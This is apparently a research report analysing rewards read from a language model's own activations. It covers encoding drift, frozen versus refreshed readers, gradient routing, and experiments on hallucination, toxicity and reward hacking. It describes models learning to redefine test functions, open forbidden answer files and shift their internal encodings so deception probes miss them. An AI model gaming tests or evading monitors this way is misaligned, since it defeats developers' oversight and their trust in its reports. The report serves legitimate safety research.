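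The penalty does not push the encoding back toward the reference model's. If the readings have drifted and the later layers have adjusted so that the outputs match the reference model's again, the reward is still computed from the drifted readings. The reward-tilted distribution that the model is moving toward therefore changes as the readings drift.

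## Whose activations are read, and which weights the reward may change

A self-read reward can use the activations of the model being trained or of a copy, and the developer can keep the readout fixed or refit it during training. These choices determine whether an encoding shift can raise the reward. Under any of them, the model can still earn reward by writing more supported claims, and no single choice rules out imitation.

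| Source of the reading | Can imitation raise the reward? | Can an encoding shift raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live model, fixed readout | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen copy | Yes | No |
| Copy refreshed during training | Yes | Yes, but only at each refresh |
| Live model, refitted readout | Yes, unless the developer also labels new outputs | Yes, between refits or on text unlike the labeled examples |

Reading activations from the model being trained takes the least compute, because the model has already computed them while writing. How much the encoding shifts depends on the training method, but it can shift even when the reading is used only as a score. When Wong and colleagues penalized a probe's score at layer 22, the shift was concentrated there and at nearby layer 18.

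### Freezing the copy

The developer can make a frozen copy by saving the weights before training, then run every new answer through it. A given text then gets the same reading throughout training, so any gain in the average reading must come from changed outputs. In the earlier example with three kinds of output, the average would rise from 0.470 to 0.625 if the outputs changed as they did there. Genuine outputs would contribute 0.035 of that gain and imitations 0.12. Imitation's share of the gain would be 77%, compared with 53% without the frozen copy, because the encoding shift would no longer contribute.

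Differentiating through the readout on a fixed text gives no gradient to the weights being trained, because the copy's activations don't depend on them. The gradient can still reach those weights through the trained model's token probabilities, which determine what text the copy reads. Fel and colleagues used a loss of this kind, which can raise the reward only by changing the trained model's outputs.

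A frozen copy needs an extra pass over each answer but often no extra memory, because standard training with a KL penalty already keeps a reference model, as *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. That paper adds a learned term to the reward, computed from representations of the prompt and response. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, was 90.8% when these representations came from a frozen model and 87.1% when they came from the model in training. This result favors a stable source, but it doesn't show whether a readout for a particular concept stays accurate.

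Even if the copy is frozen, a policy gradient can shift the trained model's own encoding as a side effect of changing its outputs. The shift doesn't affect the reward, but it matters if the developer later uses the same readout to monitor the trained model. A frozen copy also can't learn anything new, so its readings may be low for true claims that the model learned to make during training.

A model can also earn a high reward from outputs that contain the concept but are useless. Fel and colleagues penalized harmfulness as read from a frozen copy of the model, and in long runs the answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals. The low harmfulness readings were accurate, so this isn't imitation, but the reward didn't measure usefulness. A reward for factual support could similarly produce answers full of obvious facts, such as "Paris is in France".

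### Refreshing the copy

A developer can replace the copy with the current model every few hundred steps. This keeps the copy closer to the model's current knowledge and style. Between refreshes, the reward for each text is fixed, as it is with a frozen copy. At each refresh, the reward changes to reflect any encoding shift that has built up in the model since the last one.

In the three-output example, refreshing the copy at the end of the run would raise the average reading from 0.625 to 0.695 even though the outputs stayed the same. The reading of plain outputs would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, so a genuine output would earn 0.5 more reward than a plain one instead of 0.7 more. The developer can measure this with little extra work by reading the same answers with the old and new copies before switching.

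The more often the developer refreshes the copy, the more this design resembles using the live model's reading as a score. Refreshing after every step makes the two the same. With less frequent refreshes, the developer has time to check each new copy on labeled texts and reject it if its readings have become less accurate.

### Refitting the readout

A developer can refit the readout to the current model's activations instead of replacing the model that supplies them. Refitting corrects any shift that leaves the labeled classes linearly separable, but only on text that resembles the labeled examples.

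*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refit the probe on the same labeled texts every time, even as the model began to write new kinds of answers. When one trained model turned a harmful request into a harmless recipe, a newly fitted probe raised a false alarm, giving its highest harmfulness readings to the word "bomb". A probe refit on old labels can also miss a new imitation. Labeling a sample of recent outputs would help with both problems, but it would require some of the checking that the readout was supposed to replace.

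The researchers also compared updating the probe from its current weights with fitting a new one from scratch each time. The two had similar effects on behavior, but fitting from scratch left harmfulness harder to read at some later layers.

Frequent refitting can also push information into a form that no linear readout can find. Fel and colleagues showed this in a small network trained on a task where one input feature was useful but unwanted. They removed the directions that encoded the feature, then continued training, finding and removing any new directions every K steps. With K at 20 or more, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between removals. With K at 10 or less, a linear probe found almost nothing (R² of at most 0.014), but a nonlinear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). The network was still using the feature, since its accuracy right after a removal was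 0.80, above the maximum of 0.652 it could reach without the feature.

This was a single run of a toy model, and the researchers removed the feature instead of rewarding a reading of it. The task also gave the network a reason to keep using the feature. A language model could be in a similar position if its raters preferred confident answers whether or not the facts supported them. Without such a conflict, there would be less pressure to develop a nonlinear encoding.

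Refitting too rarely also causes problems. When the same researchers trained an image classifier to ignore backgrounds by penalizing a fixed direction, the network encoded the background along a new one. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps tracked this change and raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from about 85% to 95%.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post proposed including the fitting of the probe in the gradient calculation and adding the probe's accuracy to the objective. Training would then reward the model for keeping the labeled classes easy to separate. The commenter acknowledged that the model might still encode the distinction nonlinearly.

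### Hallucination training with a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on readings from a frozen copy of itself. They didn't reward the model's long answers directly. They rewarded its attempts to repair false claims in those answers, using four readouts:

1. A localization readout marks the parts of an answer that make checkable claims.
2. A classification readout estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination.
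3. For each flagged claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation.
4. A correction readout or a retraction readout, depending on the model's choice, estimates the probability that the continuation dealt with the error.

In one example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion, then added that he had won seven titles.

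The reward was the reading from step 4 multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic. The original Gemma gave these scores in words. A garbled correction therefore gets little reward even if its reading is high, which prevents some imitations. Training also included a constraint with a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

After 360 steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes sampling 32 repairs for each flagged claim and using the readouts to help choose one. It has three parts:

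| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Repairs placed in the answer improve the text that follows | 35 |
| The repairs themselves resolve false claims | 13 |

Only the 10 points come from a change in the model's unaided writing. Much of the effect of placing repairs in the answer doesn't require training. Prasad and colleagues report in their summary that the original model achieved a 24.9-point reduction from these repairs. Its overall reduction with the same monitoring was around 31%, so training and the choice among 32 repairs together account for roughly 27 of the 58 points.

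The 10-point improvement is still interesting because the reward never scored those long answers. Training the model to repair claims apparently also improved the claims it writes in the first place. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

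Prasad and colleagues also had the original Gemma rate its own repairs from 1 to 10. Choosing the best of 256 repairs by the readouts succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by these ratings. The researchers estimated that 300 steps of rewards from Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, compared with roughly $3,800 for the readouts.

Throughout training, the model could have raised its reward by imitating successful repairs. The correction and retraction readouts each had an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out examples, so they ranked a failed repair above a successful one about 12% of the time. One correction that the grader labeled a failure got a reading of 0.785. But the rate of successful repairs rose during training, which suggests that the model was mostly learning to make better repairs.

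That evidence depends on Gemini, which also graded the examples used to fit the readouts and could have missed the same errors both times. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that further training might make evasion easier than learning the behavior. Most of the improvement came by step 300, though the rate of successful corrections was still rising at step 360.

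### Whether the readouts still worked on the trained model

Prasad and colleagues tested whether they could run the readouts on the trained model instead of the frozen copy. They chose among 32 repairs using the trained model's activations, then did the same using the original model's. In a test with a single seed, the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same.

This shows that training largely preserved the ranking of repairs for a given claim, but it wouldn't reveal a uniform rise in the readings, which could make a monitor with a fixed threshold less accurate. The hallucination monitor, with its threshold at 0.7, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 on the trained model with repairs placed in its answers. These figures also depend on how well the localization readout found the claims, so they don't isolate drift.

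Prasad and colleagues concluded in their summary that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support this comparison. The reward was read from a frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations couldn't raise it, however easy that might have been. A fair comparison would need an otherwise identical run with the reward read from the model being trained, which the experiment didn't include. Goodfire, the researchers' employer, sells a platform called Silico for this kind of model design.

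Fel and colleagues at Goodfire later gave Qwen3.5-9B arithmetic puzzles and told it not to open a file containing the target number. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Penalizing a reading of this behavior from activations nearly eliminated it and raised honest solving to 96–98%. This worked when the reading came from the model being trained, with or without gradients through the readout, and when it came from a frozen model.

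The frozen model in that test was Qwen3.6-35B, a different, larger model. Its readings led to 71% honest solving on chess puzzles not used in training, compared with 48–60% for live readings. The advantage could come from freezing the reader, from using a stronger one, or both.

Their harmfulness experiments give a closer comparison, because the frozen reader was a copy of the model being trained. The live reader recalculated its direction after every update, and both readings were used only as a score. On Mistral 7B, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.01 with either reader, and both trained models answered 80% of the safe test prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the model trained with the frozen reader answered 86% of the safe prompts, and the model trained with the live reader answered 80%. With only one seed per setting, this difference could be chance. Training on live readings clearly can change behavior,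 but similar behavior doesn't show that the encodings moved by similar amounts.

### Letting reward change only desires

Byrnes's 2026 argument suggests a way to read the reward from the model's current activations during training without rewarding changes in the encoding. He gives the example of human compassion, where people can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even if they don't see or hear it. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to activations inside a learned model of the world, which makes it a naturally occurring case of a reward read from a system's own activations.

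He explains why this doesn't simply teach people to believe that their friends are fine. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places, and it trains beliefs with prediction errors and desires with reward. In a simplified version, desires are a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan is.

Suppose the belief weights are φ and the desire weights are ψ. The reading of a given thought is w·h, where h depends only on φ. The reward updates only ψ, which has no effect on that reading. The prediction objective updates φ but doesn't include the reward, so no gradient pushes the encoding toward higher readings. The policy gradient's side effect also disappears, because it requires weights that affect both the outputs and the reading.

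The encoding can still change as the system learns to predict better, so the readout may need refitting. But training doesn't favor changes that raise the reading over changes that lower it. This design's advantage over a frozen copy is that the beliefs behind the reading can keep improving.

In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes considers a case where a deception probe affects the reward and the system can already form two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the probe. Prediction learning wouldn't create the plan that escapes the probe or push the system toward it. But if the system happened to try that plan, the reward would make it more likely to try it again. The system might also reach that plan gradually, through plans that partly escape the probe and earn a little more reward each time. In this report's terms, separating the weights rules out reward-driven encoding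 shifts but leaves imitation possible.

Byrnes also warns that a reward can affect beliefs indirectly, because desires influence actions, actions determine what the system observes, and those observations train its beliefs. A system rewarded for believing that its claims have support might, for example, stop looking for evidence against them. Its beliefs would then go uncorrected even though the reward never changed them directly. He thinks similar effects make human social instincts less reliable than they seem in theory, and he allows that the approach may not work at all.

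### Whether a language model's weights can be separated

Byrnes says that brains store beliefs and desires separately, and calls this a huge difference between brains and language models. A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then usually adjusts the same weights to change what it writes. A weight that helps the model represent whether a claim has support may also affect whether it makes the claim.

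Another commenter on his post suggested approximating the separation with gradient routing. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced this method for controlling which weights learn from which data. The developer supplies a mask, a number for each weight that multiplies its gradient. With a mask m, the update becomes

θ_new = θ + η · m ∘ ∇J(θ),

where ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A mask of 0 leaves a weight unchanged, and a mask of 1 gives it the usual update. To imitate Byrnes's design, the developer would set the mask to 0 on belief weights and 1 on desire weights when training on the reward, and use a different mask for prediction.

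Cloud and colleagues used such masks to confine chosen capabilities to particular parts of a network, so that they could remove a capability by deleting the part that held it. They also separated the modules responsible for different behaviors in a reinforcement learner. The method worked even when they applied the masks to only some of the relevant data. These results show that training can separate capabilities and behaviors within a network, but not that it can separate beliefs from desires in a large language model.

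The commenter didn't claim that they could. It was unclear whether a language model has weights that encode desires but not beliefs, or whether developers could create such weights without hurting performance. Developers might have to separate the two during pretraining, or they might be able to find suitable weights in a finished model.

The simplest mask for a finished model lets the reward change only the layers after the readout, which rules out encoding shifts. But it treats everything before the readout as belief and everything after it as desire, and a model may not be organized this way. If changing a behavior requires changing the early layers, this mask prevents the change.

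Measurements of ordinary reinforcement learning give this idea limited support. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features using sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few learned features. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 but 0.060 at layer 27. This might mean that reinforcement learning mostly needs the later layers. But activations at layer 27 also reflect weight changes in all earlier layers, so the measurement doesn't show which weight changes were responsible.

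Training through an internal penalty can produce the opposite pattern. When Fel and colleagues trained a model not to rely on a direction for sycophancy, the weights changed mostly in the few layers leading up to the penalized one. A mask that protected the encoding would have blocked those changes. The model might have learned the same behavior by changing its later layers, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

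The commenter also asked whether a masked reward might still affect the encoding indirectly. This could happen if a developer trained the model to predict text it had written. The reward would have made texts with high readings more common, including any imitations, and training the model to predict those texts would then update the belief weights. The mask would still block the reward's own gradient, but the reward would influence the encoding by changing which texts the model trained on.

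## Experiments that measured whether the encoding moved

Experiments on reward hacking measured the encoding shift in detail. In these experiments, the concept is unwanted, and training can increase the reward by lowering the reading.

### Penalizing a probe's score on programming problems

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for compiling. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. In all ten training runs without a monitor, the model learned to do this.

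The researchers then added a penalty based on the activations of the model being trained. A small nonlinear probe read layer 22 of 36 and returned a score between 0 and 1, and any answer that scored above 0.48 lost 3 points. The training algorithm used the probe's output only as a score. The probe was "out-of-domain" because the researchers had fitted it to examples of lying, flattery and deliberate underperformance from unrelated tasks. On the programming task, it flagged 51% of hacks and about 10% of other answers.

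Drift is the trained model's score for an answer minus the original model's score for the same answer. A drift of −0.24 would lower an answer's score from 0.60, which carries a 3-point penalty, to 0.36, which carries no penalty.

In most of the penalized runs, the model still learned to hack. Wong and colleagues report that events followed the same order across the probe-penalty runs. The models first learned to write hacks that the probe missed even on the original activations. The probe's scores for the same answers began to drop on the trained model's activations only after these hacks had become common. The average drift was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). If that interval comes from the ten runs, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.2, so the size of the drift varied a lot. A developer who tests only the final model would see both changes but couldn't tell which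 came first.

The way GRPO compares answers may explain the order, although the researchers didn't test this. Early in training, a group of 16 answers to one problem can include correct solutions, failures and hacks, and the tests account for much of the difference in reward. Once all 16 are successful hacks, each earns 3.5 points before the penalty, so only the probe's penalty can make their rewards differ. If the probe flags four, those four get 0.5 points and advantages of about −1.73, while the other twelve get advantages of about +0.58. Every update from such a group favors low readings over high ones, so the side effect on the encoding should be strongest at this stage. The reward stops producing updates once the probe flags none of the answers.

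### Suppressing the behavior while the encoding moves

The researchers fitted a second, "in-domain" probe to programming answers from the original model and from the first three unmonitored runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.983. They repeated those three runs with a penalty from this probe, then used the same penalty in seven runs with new random seeds, which mainly determine the order of the training problems.

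The penalty suppressed hacking on both the repeated and the new seeds, but the average drift was 0.0 on the repeated seeds (−0.01 to 0.01) and −0.32 on the new ones (−0.36 to −0.27). In the new runs, training changed the outputs in the way the developers wanted and also moved the encoding, so better behavior is not evidence that the encoding stayed the same.

Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must target the representations very specifically to prevent drift. They base this on only three runs without drift, and there may be a simpler explanation for those runs. Scores can't fall below 0, so if the models' answers scored near 0 from the start, drift could hardly have lowered the scores.

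The same limit makes the result on the new seeds harder to interpret. If −0.32 is an average over all the answers, the probe must have given those answers an average score of at least 0.32 on the original activations. That is high for a very accurate probe on a model that isn't hacking. Some hacking may have survived in a form the researchers' definition excludes. They count a model as hacking when its hacks outnumber its correct answers or when its answers become mostly useless. They don't count an answer as a hack if it replaces the tests but also solves the problem.

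It is also unclear which training problems the in-domain results cover. According to an appendix, the problems used to fit the in-domain probe overlap with the easy and medium training sets, so the in-domain results apply only to the medium set. That reasoning makes little sense, because the medium set is one of the two that overlap, so "medium" may be a slip for "hard", the set used in most of the other experiments. If it isn't, the researchers fitted the probe to answers to some of the training problems, and the two probes' drift figures come from different problem sets.

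One run with the out-of-domain probe is easier to interpret. The researchers lowered the probe's threshold, so it flagged about 60% of answers at first. The model never learned to hack, so all of these were false alarms. By step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, and the average drift had reached −0.2. The shift made the probe more accurate on the answers the model was writing. But the share of hacks it caught fell from 89% to 48% on a stored set of answers that included hacks from other runs.

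A reward for factual support could cause the same problem in the opposite direction. It might correct the readings of well-supported claims that used to score too low, but also raise the readings of unsupported claims that the model has stopped writing. A developer who checked only new outputs would see an improvement. The inflated readings would appear only if the developer tested older unsupported claims or the model started writing such claims again.

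Some runs with stronger penalties instead collapsed into writing useless answers. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer. The average drift in runs that collapsed under a probe penalty was −0.62. One answer made no attempt at the problem and scored 0.03, with a drift of −0.65. The original activations would have given it about 0.68, so its low score came from the encoding shift.

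### Whether the penalty caused the drift

Attributing a shift in the encoding to the reward requires a control run trained without the readout. Wong and colleagues trained such runs, some without a monitor and some with a penalty from a language-model judge, but they don't report in the text how much the encoding drifted in either kind.

This control matters because learning to hack could lower the readings by itself. The out-of-domain probe was fit to examples labeled for deceptive intent, which depends on more than the text. A model that replaces the tests in nearly every answer may come to represent this as the normal way to do the task. The same code would then get a lower deception score even if nothing rewarded a lower score.

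Several of the other results do suggest that the penalty causes the drift. In a variant called screening, the researchers removed flagged answers from the policy gradient instead of penalizing them. Some models still learned to hack, but their encoding didn't drift, so learning to hack doesn't always cause drift in this setting. However, screened models learn only from hacks that already score below the threshold, and those scores have less room to fall. The absence of drift also fits the earlier derivation, in which drift depends on how readings and advantages vary together. Screening removes the highest readings and gives no extra points for low ones.

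Across the probe runs, penalties that were larger relative to the other rewards tended to produce more negative drift, but the correlation was only −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

The location of the drift is more informative. Readings fell around layer 22, the penalized layer, but probes fitted to the same examples showed no change at layer 9 and a slight rise at layers 27 and 35. If learning to hack had simply led the model to represent hacking as less deceptive, there would be no obvious reason for readings to fall mainly around the penalized layer. However, the researchers had picked layer 22 because its probe performed best on validation data, and its scores may also be the most sensitive to other changes. Penalizing layer 27 instead would show whether the drift moves with the penalty.

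Other reinforcement learning runs can't provide the missing baseline because they differ too much from one another. In the checkpoints where Tsatsos found almost no movement, a safety probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but Tsatsos warns against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning in general from models that changed so little. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, by contrast, about 28% of the active internal features were replaced during training.

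In their experiment with image backgrounds, Fel and colleagues also trained a control without the penalty. The direction that encoded the background barely moved in the control, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the re-encoding described earlier. But the penalty limited how much the classifier relied on that direction, and it acted through gradients, so the experiment doesn't show that a score in reinforcement learning has the same effect.

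### The disagreement over scores

Wong and colleagues say that their results contradict the earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. Separating direct pressure on the activations from the side effects of changing the outputs resolves much of this conflict. The drift is evidence against any claim that using the reading only as a score keeps a probe safe, but it doesn't refute Taufeeque and colleagues' claim that such a score puts no direct pressure on the activations.

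Experimental conditions may account for some of the rest. Wong and colleagues read the model in training, and they point out that many earlier experiments read a frozen copy, which can't reward an encoding shift. They add that some earlier setups, including the one Taufeeque and colleagues used, relied on prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to get models to hack. Wong and colleagues also used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), so the outputs could change a great deal and produce a large side effect. Timing could matter too, because a run that ended before hacking became common might show little drift. The paper doesn't vary these conditions one at a time, so it can't show which of them matter.

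Fel and colleagues' results seem to favor Taufeeque and colleagues. The original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient flowed through its score, but degraded substantially when gradients did. However, "reliable" can mean that the probe still ranks texts correctly, and a uniform fall of 0.24 in its scores wouldn't change the ranking. Wong and colleagues report the average fall and, for one run, the share of hacks caught. A probe could therefore drift as much as theirs did and still have a high AUROC. The transfer test by Prasad and colleagues also compared rankings, so it would also miss a uniform fall.

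A fixed direction can also get worse at ranking examples, even when the information stays easy to read. When Fel and colleagues penalized a language model's reliance on a sycophancy direction during preference training, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still separated the examples perfectly.

Wong and colleagues used one model with 4 billion parameters for all their runs. They also trained it to write biographies, with a probe penalizing fabricated facts. That task is the closest to a reward for factual support, but they report no drift for it. Other studies, designed mainly to test whether models can evade detectors, have found changes in both outputs and encoding.

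### Toxicity training with and without probes

An earlier, smaller experiment did compare probe readings after training with and without a probe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz trained a version of Gemma-3-1B that had not been through alignment training, and tested how it responded to toxic online comments. They fitted linear probes at layer 20, each on 500 examples, to predict whether a separate text classifier would label a response toxic.

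The researchers trained the model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments, and the loss included the probe's estimated probability of toxicity. The gradient passed through the probe, which stayed fixed. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the original model wrote five responses to each prompt. They marked the response with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, then trained the model to favor the preferred responses. For comparison, they also ran fine-tuning without a probe and DPO with the text classifier choosing the responses.

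After training, they tested three sets of probes: those used in training, others fitted to the original model but not used in training, and new ones fitted to the trained model. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
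| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In the "no probe" row, the first AUROC belongs to probes that played no part in that run.

Before training, 22% or 23% of responses were toxic. DPO lowered this rate with both sources of labels. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised it, and the probe penalty prevented very little of the increase. Each figure comes from a single training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning without a penalty made 40% of responses toxic.

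Because the comments were fixed, the fine-tuning penalty could lower the probe readings on them only by changing the encoding. When the penalty used one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than without the penalty. The held-out probes' AUROC was 0.010 lower, and the refitted probes' was slightly higher. This looks like a small shift in the encoding that mainly affected the probe in the loss. The held-out probes may have been less affected because the average cosine similarity between probes was only 0.25.

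The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly lowered all the readings together and kept their order. If so, a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. This is plausible, but they report AUROC and not the average reading, so we can't tell how far the readings fell together. A stronger penalty also had little effect on toxicity. When the penalty's weight rose from 1 to 1,000, the toxicity rate went from 37% to 34% with ten probes taking turns, and from 36% to 38% with the ten probes averaged. A model that satisfied the penalty by changing its encoding could produce this pattern, but confirming that would require the readings.

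Refitting also worked in a larger model and for a different concept. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that after Qwen3-14B was trained against continuously updated deception probes, a new probe detected dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model.

The DPO results are more surprising, because the held-out and refitted probes did worst on the model trained with the text classifier's labels, even though no probe had influenced its training. This comparison is a reason not to attribute the AUROC of 0.926 in the one-probe run to the probe.

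Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. One weakness of this explanation is that the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the responses, and the classifier's labels also require the model to tell toxic responses from harmless ones. The probes may have survived simply because the researchers scored responses from the original model before DPO began, so, as with a frozen copy, changing the encoding couldn't raise the scores. But this doesn't explain why training with the classifier's labels did more damage.

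Noise could explain part of the gap. A probe refitted to the trained model should normally do at least as well as an old one, yet on the classifier-trained model the refitted probes scored 0.770 and the held-out probes 0.866. Only 11% of that model's responses were toxic, so if the researchers again used 500 responses for each new probe, about 55 would have been toxic, roughly half as many as before training. But the probe-trained models produced only slightly more toxic responses, so a shortage of toxic examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

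## When the outputs change, whether they contain more of the concept

If a network's weights stay fixed, its encoding can't shift, so a higher reading must come from different outputs. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) shows that those outputs can still lack what the developer wanted. The researchers ran Octo-Base, a robot-control model, in a simulator. They used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that tracked the phase of the task and, in a small pilot, correlated with success. They then sampled several candidate movements and had the robot carry out the one with the highest feature score.

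The chosen movements scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four episodes. Choosing at random and choosing by a random feature each also gave one success in four. Octo alone completed all four, and the researchers' own sampling procedure completed three. Four episodes are too few to show that choosing by the feature did harm, but the much higher scores brought no visible improvement in success over random choice.

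### A correctness probe as the only reward

Choosing outputs by a reading can also work well. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a paper for a Stanford reinforcement learning course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program that checked the equations gave a reward of 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong one and 0 for anything else. After 100 training steps, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be correct. Picking the answer with the highest probe reading from 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

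Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's reading the only reward. This is an unreviewed student project with one run from each of two starting models, so the evidence is weak, but the effect was large.

| Step | Already trained on the program's score: reading | Program's score | Not yet trained on it: reading | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
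| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy call the program's score "accuracy", but it may be an average that includes the 0.1 given for well-formed wrong answers. If so, an average of 0.321 would mean that about 25% of answers were correct, close to the 23.6% they found in a separate test.

The researchers counted seven kinds of stylistic marker in the model's reasoning, such as "step by step" and "verified". In the model that supplied the probe's training examples, these markers correlated with correct answers (0.32), and 15% of outputs contained at least three kinds. By the end of the second run, every output contained at least three kinds, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. One output followed the template but used a number that wasn't in the puzzle. Because the run started from a different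 model than the one that supplied the examples, this comparison doesn't show how much of the style the run added.

The outputs look like imitations, but the experiment doesn't exclude an encoding shift. The researchers took the readings from a copy of the model that they reloaded from the latest checkpoint every round, and they don't report readings of the final outputs from the original copy. Part of the rise from 0.45 to 0.99 could therefore come from the encoding, though an encoding shift alone can't explain the fall in accuracy, which requires different outputs.

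The same probe helped with selection but failed as a reward, probably because selection leaves the model unchanged. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost never appear among 16 samples. Training repeatedly samples outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more common, so after 100 steps the probe was scoring text unlike the text it had been fitted to.

In another run, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the reading by the program's score. Accuracy reached 61.7% instead of collapsing, compared with 60.7% for training on the program's score alone. Under this rule, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, however high its reading. It can still earn more than a correct answer, for example if the wrong answer has a reading of 1 and the correct one has a reading of 0.05.

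### Whether training made the direction causal

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training on the probe's reading gave the probe's direction control over the model's accuracy. Before this training, steering along that direction changed accuracy by −7.2, +2.1 or −3.1 percentage points relative to a random direction, depending on the steering strength. Afterwards, the differences were +4.1, +8.3 and −5.2 points.

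The claim rests on the 8.3-point difference, which is weak evidence. If each condition had about 100 samples, as in the earlier test, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. Most of the difference came from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the push along the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. A stronger push reversed the sign. Without steering, the same model scored 23.7% in one test and 27.8% in another, which gives an idea of the noise.

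### Rewards for confidence

Some rewards measure the model's confidence directly from its output probabilities and need no fitted probe. Self-certainty compares the probabilities pₜ for each token with a uniform distribution U, which treats all tokens as equally likely, and averages over a text of T tokens:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ).

With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would give 1.61. The result doesn't depend on whether the more likely token is correct.

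Training can raise the self-certainty of a fixed text only by changing the output probabilities. A change that leaves those probabilities the same does not raise the reward, so experiments with these rewards show what can go wrong without such a change.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for confident predictions, and their accuracy on math problems rose along with their confidence. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that training base models on such rewards initially matched or beat training them on verified answers, but that the rewards did little for models already trained to follow instructions.

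In longer runs, accuracy eventually fell. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems and rewarded each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. Accuracy at first matched that of training on the true answers, but later it fell while the reward kept rising. They also tuned five rewards based on confidence or agreement, and performance eventually declined in nearly all settings. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

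The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text produced very short answers, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because a model can predict repeated text confidently. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that rewarding self-certainty alone made outputs collapse to templates of about 100 tokens. For a developer who wants correct answers, all of these changes raise the reward without making the answers more correct.

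*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported the most extreme case. Between steps 30 and 80 of a run on Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. The run used self-certainty only as a score in a policy gradient. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced this training method, had reported that it was stable, with a collapse only from optimizing self-certainty directly. The newer result shows that a policy gradient doesn't reliably prevent the collapse, though it may delay it.

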